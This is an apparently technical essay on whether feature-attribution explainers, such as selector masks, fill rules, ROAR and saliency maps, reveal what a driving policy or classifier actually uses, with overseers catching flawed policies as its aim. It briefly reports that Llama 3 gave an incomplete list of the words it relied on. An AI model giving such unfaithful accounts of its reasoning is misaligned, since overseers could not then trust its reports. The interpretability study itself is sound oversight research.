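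The definition covers both leaks. A patch of sky is irrelevant to the steering, but the explainer's choice of patch reveals which way the car will turn. The other explainer shows only the line the car follows. If the yellow line bends left, the car turns left with probability 3/4 when nothing else is known. But this explainer shows the yellow line only when the sign is up, so its choice to show that line makes the left turn certain.

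Puli and colleagues describe another form, in which the explainer picks whichever input makes the right answer look most likely. Their example is the film review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." The explainer may use the last words to work out that the review is negative, then show "terrible" instead. That word is generally stronger evidence of a negative review, but here it describes the day.

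Puli and colleagues say a score weakly detects encoding if no explanation that encodes can achieve the best possible score, and strongly detects it if every explanation that doesn't encode scores above every one that does. The difference matters when people limit the size of explanations, because the best possible score may then be out of reach and the highest-scoring explanation may be one that encodes.

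They express EVAL-X as an average log-probability,

$$\text{EVAL-X}(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y \mid x_v = a)\big],$$

where $v$ and $a$ are the inputs and values that the explainer $e$ shows. Zero is the best score when the input fully determines the action. They proved that EVAL-X detects encoding weakly but not strongly. To reach the best score, the shown values must predict the action as well as the whole input does, which leaves nothing for the choice to add. Below the best score there is no such guarantee.

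### The arithmetic for the driving policy

Two explainers that each show one input illustrate the problem. One shows the line the car is following, and the other always shows the yellow line.

The followed line's value equals the action in all eight rows. EVAL-X doesn't know how the explainer chose the line, so it gives the action the probability that follows from the value alone. If a line bends left, the car turns left with probability $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac34$, because half the time the car follows that line and half the time it follows the other. The same calculation gives 3/4 for a line that doesn't bend left and a car that doesn't turn. The score is therefore

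$$\ln 0.75 \approx -0.29.$$

The yellow line's value equals the action only three times in four. Always showing it scores

$$0.75 \ln 0.75 + 0.25 \ln 0.25 \approx -0.216 - 0.347 \approx -0.56.$$

EVAL-X gives the followed line a much higher score. Neither explainer shows the sign, but only the first uses it to decide what to show. Someone studying that explainer's output would find that the displayed value always matched the steering, and could easily conclude that the car follows whichever line appears and ignores signs.

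To penalise this, Puli and colleagues measure how much the choice adds. Their encoding term is the average mutual information between the choice and the action once the shown values are known,

$$\phi(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v; Y \mid x_v = a)\big].$$

It is zero exactly when the explainer doesn't encode. For the followed line, take the case where the explainer shows $A = 1$. Given only that $A = 1$, the uncertainty (entropy) about the action is $-0.75\ln 0.75 - 0.25 \ln 0.25 \approx 0.562$ nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Knowing the choice splits this case in two. If the explainer chose $A$, the turn is certain and no uncertainty remains. If it chose $B$, the car follows the white line, which is a coin toss and leaves $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Each is equally likely, so

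$$\phi = 0.562 - \left(\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.693\right) \approx 0.22.$$

The other cases give the same figure by symmetry. The combined score, STRIPE-X, is

$$\text{STRIPE-X}(e) = \text{EVAL-X}(e) - \alpha\,\phi(e),$$

and Puli and colleagues set $\alpha = 20$ in their experiments. The next table applies it to five explainers of the driving policy.

| What the explainer shows | EVAL-X | $\phi$ | STRIPE-X |
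|:--|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| The followed line | −0.29 | 0.22 | −4.60 |
| Always the yellow line | −0.56 | 0 | −0.56 |
| Nothing | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| The sign and the followed line | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both lines if they agree, otherwise the sign and the followed line | 0 | 0 | 0 |

STRIPE-X now ranks the followed line last, and any $\alpha$ above about 1.3 would put the followed line below the yellow line. STRIPE-X also ranks the followed line below an explainer that shows nothing. Strong detection requires this because a blank explanation doesn't encode, but it makes STRIPE-X a poor guide to which explanation is most informative.

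The last two rows matter more for oversight. At $S = A = B = 1$, one of these explainers shows the sign and the yellow line, which the policy read, and the other shows both lines. Both have perfect scores because both always show a sufficient set. If an explainer passes a test for encoding, the values it displays predict the action, but the policy may not have used them.

### STRIPE-X on images, and what it found in REAL-X

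Puli and colleagues built an image task with the same structure as the driving policy. Each image has four patches. A coloured patch on the left determines whether the label comes from the upper or lower picture on the right, each of which shows a cat or a dog. They scored five explainers, and higher scores are better.

| What the explainer shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|:--|:-:|:-:|:-:|
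| The colour and the picture it points to | no | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower picture | no | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| A patch whose position signals the label | yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best supports the label | yes | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The picture the colour points to, without the colour | yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |

With EVAL-X, two of the three explainers that encode score higher than the one that always shows the lower picture, and ROAR gave the same two as high a score as the complete explanation. With STRIPE-X, all three encoding explainers score below −0.69, the score for predicting the label with no information. In theory, an explainer that doesn't encode can't score below that, so a lower score is a warning sign of encoding.

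The last explainer was only narrowly flagged. Its two scores differ by 0.46, which with $\alpha = 20$ implies an encoding term of about 0.023 nats. If colours and animals were evenly and independently mixed, the exact value would be 0.22, as for the driving policy, so the estimate captured only about a tenth of the encoding. With $\alpha = 10$ the score would have been about −0.64, and the explainer would not have been flagged. The theorem behind strong detection guarantees that some $\alpha$ is large enough for any given pair of explanations, but how large depends on how much the explainer encodes. For two equally likely actions, $\alpha = 20$ guarantees detection only when the encoding term exceeds about 0.035 nats.

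Jethani and colleagues had designed REAL-X to prevent encoding, but it still encoded when Puli and colleagues then ran it on the same task, limited to one patch per image. For every image, it chose the picture that the colour pointed to and left out the colour. On artificial data with a switch input and a limit of one input, it did the same for at least 80% of observations.

The driving policy shows why. Suppose REAL-X has an ideal stand-in. Keeping the sign and the followed line makes the action certain and adds $2\lambda$ to the loss. Keeping the followed line alone adds $0.29 + \lambda$, and keeping nothing adds 0.69. If the penalty $\lambda$ is below 0.29, the best mask has two inputs. If $\lambda$ is between 0.29 and 0.41, the best mask omits the sign and keeps only a line whose bend matches the action. A moderately high penalty therefore has the same effect as a strict limit of one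 input. The stand-in has learned no code, but the selector uses the sign to find the most persuasive single input, and the mask doesn't show that it did.

Encoding can also occur without a trained selector. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model, to judge short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", which ended either with "That is it" or with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They told the model to list every word it had relied on. For more than 70% of the reviews, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the closing sentence, which determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78. An overseer who reads a model's own list of reasons can therefore also miss the text that determined which words mattered.

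### Random values in place of a fixed marker

Hide&Seek tries to keep joint training, which is fast, without the code. Ellinson and colleagues begin with a result about switch inputs that is more general than the lemma of Jethani and colleagues, because the branches may use the same inputs. Suppose the action depends on an input $X_i$ only through which of several ranges $A_1, \dots, A_N$ it falls in. A selector can remove $X_i$ whenever it falls in one chosen range, and the stand-in can treat the removal marker as meaning "it was in that range". The predictions stay as good as before and the masks get smaller, so the training objective prefers this arrangement to the honest one. Choosing the commonest range lets the selector omit the input at a rate of

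$$\max_k P(X_i \in A_k).$$

This is a lower bound on how often a selector can leave out an input that matters without making the prediction less accurate. For the road-works sign, the bound is 1/2, since a selector can leave the sign out whenever it is down. If the sign were up on only 1% of roads, the bound would be 99%. The bound doesn't predict the result of training, which may not produce this code, or may produce one that omits more, as in the explainer that shows only the followed line.

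Hide&Seek replaces removed inputs with random draws, so nothing marks which inputs were removed. If the selector removes the sign when it is down, the replacement is "up" half the time, and the stand-in may then follow the wrong line. Ellinson and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets with a switch input that splits the data in half.

| Method | Switch input kept (median) | Relevant inputs found | Selections that were irrelevant | Run time |
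|:--|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| Hide&Seek | 100% | 97–99% | 3–4% | 5 s |
| REAL-X | 100% | 88–98% | 4–15% | 76 s |
| INVASE | about 51% | 83–90% | 1–9% | 79 min |
| L2X | about 58% | 44–53% | 47–65% | 3 s |

The switch accounted for nearly all the relevant inputs that INVASE missed. When Ellinson and colleagues corrected that input by hand, INVASE found at least 99.8% of the relevant inputs. They note that INVASE kept the switch at a rate close to the 50% the theory allows, although this may be partly luck. In single runs on data with varying amounts of correlation, it kept the switch from 6% to 84% of the time.

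REAL-X protected the switch just as well as Hide&Seek in this test. Hide&Seek's advantage over it lies in speed and in the other inputs.

### Whether the defence holds when inputs are correlated

Ellinson and colleagues argue that the mask can't leak the answer if each removed input is replaced with a value drawn from its distribution given the kept inputs, because the stand-in then can't distinguish real values from replacements. Such draws are hard to make, so Hide&Seek draws each value separately, ignoring the other inputs. When inputs are correlated, this produces unusual combinations, and a stand-in that detected them could infer which inputs the selector had removed.

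In tests that raised the correlation between every pair of inputs in steps from 0 to 0.9, Hide&Seek kept the switch at least 99.4% of the time. It performed worse on real credit records, where bills and payments in successive months resemble each other. With a switch in the data, it found 87% to 96% of the relevant inputs, but 28% to 39% of its selections were irrelevant. It still did better overall than REAL-X and INVASE on these three tests. The scores cover all the inputs together, so they don't measure leakage separately.

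Camera images are a harder case than either. Neighbouring pixels are usually almost identical, so a region filled with separate random draws looks like static. Even if each pixel were only black or white, 20 random pixels would all match their surroundings only about once in a million times. A stand-in could learn to find the static, and so infer the shape of the mask, much more easily than it could learn the correlations in a table of bills. Hide&Seek tested its method on images of handwritten 3s and 8s. The method highlighted the left-hand arcs that distinguish the two digits, which is encouraging, but a plausible highlight can't rule out a code. Ellinson and colleagues also tried a more elaborate way of drawing replacements that respects correlations. It did no better, and they acknowledge that its guarantee fails when the mask depends on the data, as a selector's always does.

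The same dependence causes trouble even with independent inputs. Give the driving policy a fourth input that has nothing to do with steering, such as whether a street light is on, and suppose it is on half the time. The selector removes everything else, keeps the street light when its value happens to equal the action, and otherwise lets a random draw replace it. The value that reaches the stand-in now equals the action with probability

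$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac34.$$

An irrelevant input now predicts the policy's choice as well as the yellow line does. The stand-in can use it without distinguishing replacements from real values, because the selector has filtered the real ones. So the argument that a leak is impossible fails, even when the draws are ideal. For this policy, an honest mask or an empty one always gives a lower loss than the code, and the good results on switch inputs are consistent with that. The code might give the lowest loss for a policy whose honest explanation needed many more inputs.

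Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, describe this kind of filtering in text models. A selector can make an unrelated pattern predict the label, even when the two are uncorrelated in the original data. In one beer review, the selector's whole explanation for a positive verdict on the beer's appearance was a full stop. To test the effect, they had a selector keep 10% of each review more or less at random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, while one trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the first predictor did badly on new reviews and had probably memorised much of its training set, and because a random selection can't encode the label.

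Their remedy uses a third network, the attacker, which searches each text for a selection that makes the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor has learned to treat full stops as a sign of positive reviews, the attacker can find full stops in negative ones. The predictor then trains to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative by giving every answer equal probability. This remedy doesn't depend on how removed inputs are filled.

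### Which arrangements leak, and what a frozen policy prevents

A private code, like the patches of sky, can arise only if the predictor learns from the selector's masks, so it is a risk in joint training, as in L2X and INVASE. Random replacement makes such a code harder to establish but doesn't rule it out. Training the stand-in on random masks does rule it out, apart from errors in the stand-in. Those errors can matter, since Puli and colleagues construct a case in which a badly estimated evaluator gives a perfect score to an explanation made of pure noise. The omission of switch inputs is more widespread. Joint training with a fixed marker rewards this omission at any penalty, and REAL-X also omits the switch when the penalty or a size limit leaves no room for it.

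With a frozen policy, as in SSINet, no code can develop, because the policy's weights never change. A particular patch of sky won't make the policy turn left unless it already responds to that patch. Freezing the policy also rules out some masks that would work with a stand-in. When the sign is up and only the yellow line bends left, a stand-in can reproduce the policy's choice from the yellow line alone. The frozen policy, which receives zeros for removed inputs, makes that choice only if the mask also keeps the sign.

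But the selector can still exploit the policy's existing responses. The table below gives the best masks for the frozen policy, using zeros as replacements, squared difference as the mismatch, and a penalty of 0.4 per input.

| Situation | Rows | Best mask |
|:--|:-:|:--|
| The car doesn't turn left | 4 | nothing |
| The car turns left and the white line bends left | 3 | $B$ |
| The car turns left and the white line doesn't | 1 | $S$ and $A$ |

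Every mask reproduces the action. Yet the sign appears in only one row of the eight, although the policy reads it in all of them, and a blank mask reveals with certainty that the car didn't turn. By the definition of Puli and colleagues this is encoding, and there is a lot of it. A blank mask removes all of the 0.693 nats of uncertainty about the action. Choosing to show $B = 1$ removes all of the 0.562 nats that remain once $B$ is known, because the explainer shows $B$ alone in every case where $B = 1$ and the car turns. The choice of $S$ and $A$ adds nothing to their values. The encoding term is therefore

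$$\tfrac48 \cdot 0.693 + \tfrac38 \cdot 0.562 + \tfrac18 \cdot 0 \approx 0.56,$$

about two and a half times the figure for the explainer that shows only the followed line.

No network learned this code. It exists because the policy treats zero as "no sign" or "no bend", so removing an input still gives the policy specific information. If random draws replaced the zeros, a blank mask would lead to a left turn half the time and would no longer match the action. If the inputs are independent, the frozen policy's average response to random draws equals the prediction of REAL-X's ideal stand-in. With a low enough penalty, the selector would then have to keep the sign wherever the lines disagree.

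## What it means to remove an input from a policy

Filling removed inputs with random draws instead of zeros can change which mask is best, even though the policy and the observation stay the same. Any test that keeps or removes inputs, whether or not it uses a selector, depends on what replaces the removed inputs, so an input is "enough" or "needed" only relative to that replacement.

### One left turn under four removal rules

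The next table gives the chance that the driving policy still turns left at $S = A = B = 1$ when we keep only the listed inputs. "Separate draws" replace each removed input with a random value chosen independently of the other inputs. "Conditional draws" use only values that fit the inputs kept. For that column, we again assume that the yellow and white lines always bend the same way.

| Inputs kept | Zeros | Ones | Separate draws | Conditional draws |
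|:--|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| none | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $S$ | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $A$ | 0 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| $B$ | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| $S$, $A$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $S$, $B$ | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $A$, $B$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest set of inputs that guarantees the turn depends on what replaces the removed inputs. It is $\{B\}$ if they are replaced with zeros and the empty set if they are replaced with ones. If the replacements are drawn separately, it is either $\{S, A\}$ or $\{A, B\}$, and if they are drawn conditionally, either line alone is enough.

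Replacing removed inputs with zeros picks out the unread white line, as it did under SSINet's objective, because a zero in place of $S$ means "no sign". The masked observation is the same road without the road works, where the car would follow the white line to the left. The mask correctly shows that the car would turn here if there were no road works, but people would take it as the reason for a turn made at road works. The empty mask works in the four rows without a left turn because an observation of all zeros is a road with no sign and no bend to the left.

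Replacing removed inputs with ones produces the opposite bias. Every left turn is then preserved without keeping any inputs, and at $S = A = B = 0$ the smallest mask that preserves the action is $\{A\}$, again the one input the policy didn't read. No constant is neutral for a switch input, because either value of $S$ makes the policy follow one of the lines.

The results of necessity tests vary just as much with the choice of replacement. When we remove the yellow line and keep $S$ and $B$, its comprehensiveness is 1 if we replace it with zeros, 1/2 with separate draws, and 0 with ones or conditional draws. Yet the yellow line is the only single input whose change would have prevented this turn.

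SSINet has this difficulty with real images. Shi and colleagues warned that their method may fail on the Atari game Tennis because the feature that matters there is black. A black pixel stays at zero whatever its mask weight, so the selector can't show or hide a black object by changing the weights on it. The size penalty therefore pushes those weights down. To fix this, they added a small value to every pixel so that black objects no longer match the fill.

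The fix separates the object from the fill, but the fill is still black, so removal changes bright pixels much more than dark ones. Shi and colleagues criticised older methods that paint over part of an image with a constant colour, because the colour introduces unwanted information. The same objection applies to their black fill.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proved that the best explanation can change with the fill even for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one pixel has weight 2 and value 0.9, and another has weight 5 and value 0.1. Setting each to zero changes the output by 1.8 and 0.5 respectively, so the first looks more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each changes the output by 1 and 2.5 on average, so the second looks more important.

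They also compared more than 15 explanation methods on ImageNet photographs, using 11 fills. In the deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first, the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the fill. They point out that someone could choose a fill to favour a particular method.

### The question each rule answers

| Removal rule | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|:--|:--|:--|
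| Zero or another constant | What would the policy do if the input had this value? | The value may have a meaning, such as "no sign". |
| Blur | What would it do without the fine detail? | A lake looks much the same when blurred, so it seems not to matter. |
| Average | What would it do if the input were typical? | The average may never occur, as with half a sign. |
| Separate draws | What would it do if the input varied independently of the rest? | Some combinations are impossible. |
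| Conditional draws | What do the kept inputs reveal about its action? | An input the policy never reads can get credit. |

Most of the theoretical argument is about the last two. Covert and colleagues argue that only conditional draws are consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Separate draws go wrong, for example, when the lines always agree. If the white line bends left, the yellow line must too, so learning about the yellow line shouldn't change the prediction. But with separate draws, the chance of a left turn rises from 3/4 given the white line alone to 1 given both. With conditional draws, it is 1 in both cases.

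*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows a drawback of this consistency. The paper describes a linear model trained on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Separate draws gave body mass index no credit for the predictions, but conditional draws gave it some because it was correlated with inputs the model did use.

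They conclude that the choice depends on whether someone wants to explain the model or the world. In a simulated drug study, 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, and conditional draws found more of the 40. In a study of loan applications, separate draws did better at identifying which changes would most reduce an applicant's predicted risk of default. (That test was almost bound to favour them. It moved the top-ranked inputs to their averages, and for a linear model the credit that separate draws give an input is exactly the effect of doing so.)

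Researchers still disagree about which kind of draw to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend separate draws for almost all uses, because using conditional draws confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional draws for risk management, because separate draws test the model on data it will never receive and can greatly exaggerate the importance of correlated inputs.

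An overseer who wants to know which inputs the policy uses should usually side with Janzing and colleagues. If the two lines have always bent the same way, only a road where they diverge can show which one the car follows. One proposed compromise keeps separate draws but allows only realistic combinations, which would rule out that road. Conditional draws can help spot proxies, as when a model that never receives a sensitive attribute relies on inputs correlated with it, though Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation analysis can find these too.

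The case for using impossible combinations is weaker when nothing in training determined how the policy responds to them. The three-input policy has a definite rule for every combination. A camera network also returns an action for any image, but its action may be largely arbitrary when the image is unlike those it was trained on.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Filling with the average shows how this happens. The average of $S$ is one half, a value $S$ never takes on a road. Suppose one program follows the yellow line when $S > \tfrac12$ and another when $S \ge \tfrac12$, and both treat a line as bending left only if its value is above one half. The two programs agree on all eight possible observations, so no amount of driving data could favour one over the other. But when $S = A = B = 1$ and removed inputs are replaced by their averages, the smallest mask that preserves the turn is $\{B\}$ for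 the first program and $\{A\}$ for the second.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue against using out-of-distribution inputs to explain a model. They say that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but the model's response to an unfamiliar input depends largely on its random starting weights and its designers' choices. The usual complaint had been that nobody can tell whether a model's performance fell because it lost information or because the input looked strange. They reply that there is no such ambiguity for one trained model, since replacing the inputs is what changed the prediction. Their own argument seems the better one for oversight, because two training runs could produce models that drive equally well but have different explanations.

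Medical images show how large the effect can be. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a network that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out parts of the scan that didn't matter, it answered "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. The errors weren't random but leaned towards "healthy". They measure this missingness bias by how far masking shifts the overall mix of answers:

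$$\text{bias} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{answers on masked inputs} \,\big\|\, \text{answers on whole inputs}\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and is zero when they are the same. If a researcher sets each of the driving policy's inputs to zero with probability 1/2, left turns fall from half of all cases to a quarter, and the bias is 0.13. This happens even though every masked observation is an ordinary road, so the bias can reveal a fill that carries a meaning as well as one that looks strange.

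Picard and colleagues found that, among existing fills, the more realistic ones removed less evidence. They measured the evidence removed by how far the network's output scores fell, and realism by how close the filled image was to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. The insertion test starts from a fully filled image and restores the most important pixels first, and 80% of its score came from out-of-distribution images.

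Image generators face the same trade-off. Picard and colleagues describe a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a generator is used to replace the snow, it fills the space with more snow, because snow fits the rest of the picture. The evidence is still there, so the test wrongly indicates that the snow didn't matter. Conditional draws produce the same error for the yellow line, because they restore it from the white one.

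They propose a fill made for each network, an image optimised so that the last layer before the output receives only zeros. It gave a better balance than the other fills. It may suit a classifier that detects evidence for each label, but it's less clear what would be neutral for a policy that always has to choose an action.

### Retraining on masked data

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with strange inputs by training new networks on them. Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

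1. Rank the pixels of every image with the explanation method under test.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, in both the training and the test images.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy.

Five networks were trained for each setting, and the share of the input removed ranged from 10% to 90%. A larger drop in accuracy is taken to indicate a better explanation method.

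The case for retraining rests on a comparison of image classifiers. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced. New networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still available, and much of the original network's loss of accuracy occurred because it had not been trained on images like these.

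Another test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information. The worst possible ranking put those four last. When inputs were removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the inputs, all uninformative, had been removed. On photographs, three popular methods of ranking inputs, including plain gradients, did no better than a random ranking.

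However, a retrained network has new weights and, like the new policies trained on SSINet's pixels, can use clues that the original did not use. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they are evaluating a different network from the one they set out to explain. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original as well. If it doesn't, the pixels may have been useless, or the same information may have been available elsewhere. They therefore remove inputs in stages, so that accuracy will drop sharply once every copy of the information is gone.

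This doesn't work for the driving policy. If the two lines always agree, a new policy can do without any one input and still make no mistakes. Removing both lines cuts its accuracy to 50%, so ROAR can show that the lines matter. But removing the sign makes no difference at any stage, because whichever line is left gives the answer. ROAR would therefore never show that the sign matters, although the original policy reads it every time.

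Song, Cha and Seo found a more general fault in ROAR in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; updated version presented in 2026). They blurred the importance maps that explanation methods had produced, without using the network or the images. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

The likely reason is that blurred maps remove pixels in solid blocks. On photographs of birds, networks retrained with a random half of the pixels removed reached 71% accuracy, but only 28% when the removed half was a single random rectangle. Both sets of pixels were chosen without using the network, yet ROAR would rate the rectangle as a far better explanation.

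They prove the point with an example that has two inputs, where the correct label always equals the first. One explanation ranks highest whichever input the model relies on. Another always ranks the first input highest, whatever the model does. The second explanation contains no information about the model, but it gets a better ROAR score because removing the first input always removes the information needed to predict the label. A good ROAR score therefore shows that the removed pixels helped to identify the label, but it doesn't show that the network used them.

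### Training the policy to expect masks

Hase and colleagues also train on masked inputs, but they train the model that people will use, a method they call counterfactual training. Each training batch contains every text twice, once whole and once with most of the words removed at random, and both copies have the same correct label. The model has therefore seen masked text before anyone tries to explain it.

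They started by comparing five ways of removing words from the inputs of ordinary models:

- telling the model's attention layers to ignore them
- putting a special mask symbol in their place
- cutting them out and closing the gap
- setting their numerical representations to zero
- averaging over replacements suggested by a language model

The same random words were removed under each rule, and a larger loss of accuracy was taken as a sign of a stranger input. Accuracy fell least under the first two rules. Replacing words with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse than using the mask symbol, and averaging over suggested words was often more than 10 points worse than the best rule.

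That last result has another explanation. A language model asked to fill the gap in "the film was ___" may well suggest "great" for a review that said "dull". The new sentence is normal but contains false evidence. A strange input and a misleading one can both lower accuracy, so the comparison doesn't prove that realistic replacements are more out-of-distribution.

Counterfactual training nearly eliminated the differences between the rules it was tried with, but it wasn't tried with the suggested words. It improved accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on whole text by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

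The explanations then scored worse. For the best explanations found by random search, comprehensiveness on BoolQ fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the sufficiency score rose from −1.5 to 15.4, where lower is better. Hase and colleagues suggest that strange inputs push ordinary models to extreme confidence more easily, which makes good scores easier to find. Explanations for ordinary models may therefore look good partly because of the masking itself.

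This is a better remedy than ROAR for a developer who plans ahead, because the explained model is also the deployed model. Hase and colleagues make the same criticism of EVAL-X, whose separate evaluator may not reflect the model that does the task. But an overseer who receives a finished policy and retrains it this way has made a new policy, which may make its choices for different reasons. The training also needs a marker that means only "removed". Zero wouldn't work for the road-works sign, because the policy couldn't tell a hidden sign from an absent one.

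Sridhar and colleagues' 2026 method, MCal, adds a small linear layer after the original network's output and trains only that layer, so that the corrected answer on a masked input matches the network's answer on the whole input. They recommend a separate correction for each share of inputs removed. Across eight medical datasets, MCal often reduced missingness bias at least as much as retraining, although retraining did better on the brain scans.

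MCal takes little compute and needs no access to the weights, but it can correct only what shows up in the output. Suppose a researcher fits it to the driving policy with zeros as the fill and two of the three inputs removed at random. The masked policy turns left only when the mask keeps $B$ and $B = 1$. Given the whole observation, the policy turns left in 75% of those cases and 45% of the others. At $S = A = B = 1$, the corrected policy therefore gives the left turn a probability of 0.75 when it receives only the white line and 0.45 when it receives only the yellow one. MCal has corrected the overall rate of left turns, but the white line, which the policy did not read, still looks more important than the yellow line, which the car followed.

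Researchers still choose between imperfect tests. *H-Sets* (2026), which looks for groups of pixels that work together, rejected ROAR because retraining takes a lot of computation, and the insertion and deletion tests because the values they use to fill in removed pixels create artefacts. It used ROAD, which replaces removed pixels with noisy estimates. But when Song and colleagues tested blurred maps with ROAD, blurring improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons, so ROAD still gives better scores to maps that highlight solid blocks.

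### Changing the game instead of the pixels

In a simulator, a researcher can avoid fills altogether by changing the world and letting the simulator draw the new image. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, did this with Atari games. They used a version of the games in which they could move any object, and they distinguished three kinds of intervention:

| Intervention | What changes | Example |
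|:--|:--|:--|
| Distortion | The pixels only | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | The pixels and the state of the game, but not the concept under study | Reflecting the scene in a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | The pixels, the state and the concept under study | Moving the player somewhere else |

Masks and blurs are mostly distortions. They produce images that the game itself could never draw.

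Atrey and colleagues first surveyed how researchers used saliency maps, which are heat maps that mark important pixels. They found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers on reinforcement learning. Forty of these proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were hard to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

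Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own, using three kinds of saliency map. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. According to a well-known account, trained agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim at it. The maps highlighted the area around a tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel when they shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it grew weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right. Reflecting the ball and paddle as well didn't restore it.

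In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's rewards changed by different amounts, but the highlight on the score varied over time in nearly the same way in each case. Changes in reward correlated only weakly with changes in saliency (0.04 to 0.27).

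The third claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies. In recorded play, one of the five enemies tended to be brighter on the saliency map when it was closer to the player, with a correlation of −0.28 between distance and saliency. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations for all five were between −0.06 and 0.04. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them.

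Shi and colleagues rejected this conclusion in their 2021 paper on temporal-spatial explanations, arguing that the test doesn't work for recurrent agents, which have a memory. They also argued that the test measures whether the maps agree with human inspection, whereas a map is supposed to show the regions the model relies on.

The point about memory is a real limitation, and Atrey and colleagues had already said that repeated interventions wouldn't suit agents with memory. But it doesn't weaken the results for agents without memory. The objection about human concepts is stronger. An agent might respond to a tunnel on the right and ignore one on the left, in which case a map that fades as the tunnel moves left is accurate. The Breakout test therefore refutes people's interpretation of the map, but the map itself may still be accurate.

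The Amidar score can be read the same way. Changing the score changed how well the agent played, so the agent was using it, as the map suggested. The agent may have depended on the score equally throughout and played worse when the numbers were wrong. The map couldn't show how the agent used the score or what would happen when it changed.

This defence gives up much of the maps' original purpose. Shi and colleagues wanted explanations that make sense to a layperson, and a layperson who sees a tunnel highlighted will conclude that the agent aims at tunnels. They also scored their masks against hand-marked lane lines, which tests agreement with human concepts. Atrey and colleagues tested older kinds of saliency map, so neither side has shown how a trained selector would perform.

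Changing the world can also remove more than one input at a time. Deleting the road works from a driving simulator would remove both the sign and the yellow line. At $S = A = B = 1$, this fat-hand intervention produces the same observation as the zero-filled mask $\{B\}$. To test the sign alone, a researcher has to keep the yellow line, straighten the white line that serves as the sign's backup, and compare the road with and without the sign. Both scenes are complete, with nothing masked, but the researcher has to think of the sign before running the test.

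## Whether such explanations catch policies that act for the wrong reasons

An overseer often doesn't know what is wrong with a policy, or whether anything is. The most direct test of whether explanations would help is to plant a flaw in a model, show the model's explanations to people who don't know about the flaw, and count how often they find it. Because the experimenter planted the flaw, they know it is there. The test also needs models without a flaw, since a method that flagged every model would catch all the flawed ones too.

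Suppose a developer makes a flawed copy of the driving policy, and the copy always follows the white line, like the stand-in that ignored the sign. At road works, the copy steers correctly only when the two lines agree, and then for the wrong reason. The next table gives the best masks for both policies on roads where the lines agree. Each frozen policy acts on the masked input, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong action and 0.2 for each kept input.

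| $S$, $A$, $B$ | Zeros: original | Zeros: flawed copy | Random draws: original | Random draws: flawed copy |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| 0, 0, 0 | nothing | nothing | $\{S,B\}$ or $\{A,B\}$ | $B$ |
| 0, 1, 1 | $B$ | $B$ | $\{S,B\}$ or $\{A,B\}$ | $B$ |
| 1, 0, 0 | nothing | nothing | $\{S,A\}$ or $\{A,B\}$ | $B$ |
| 1, 1, 1 | $B$ | $B$ | $\{S,A\}$ or $\{A,B\}$ | $B$ |

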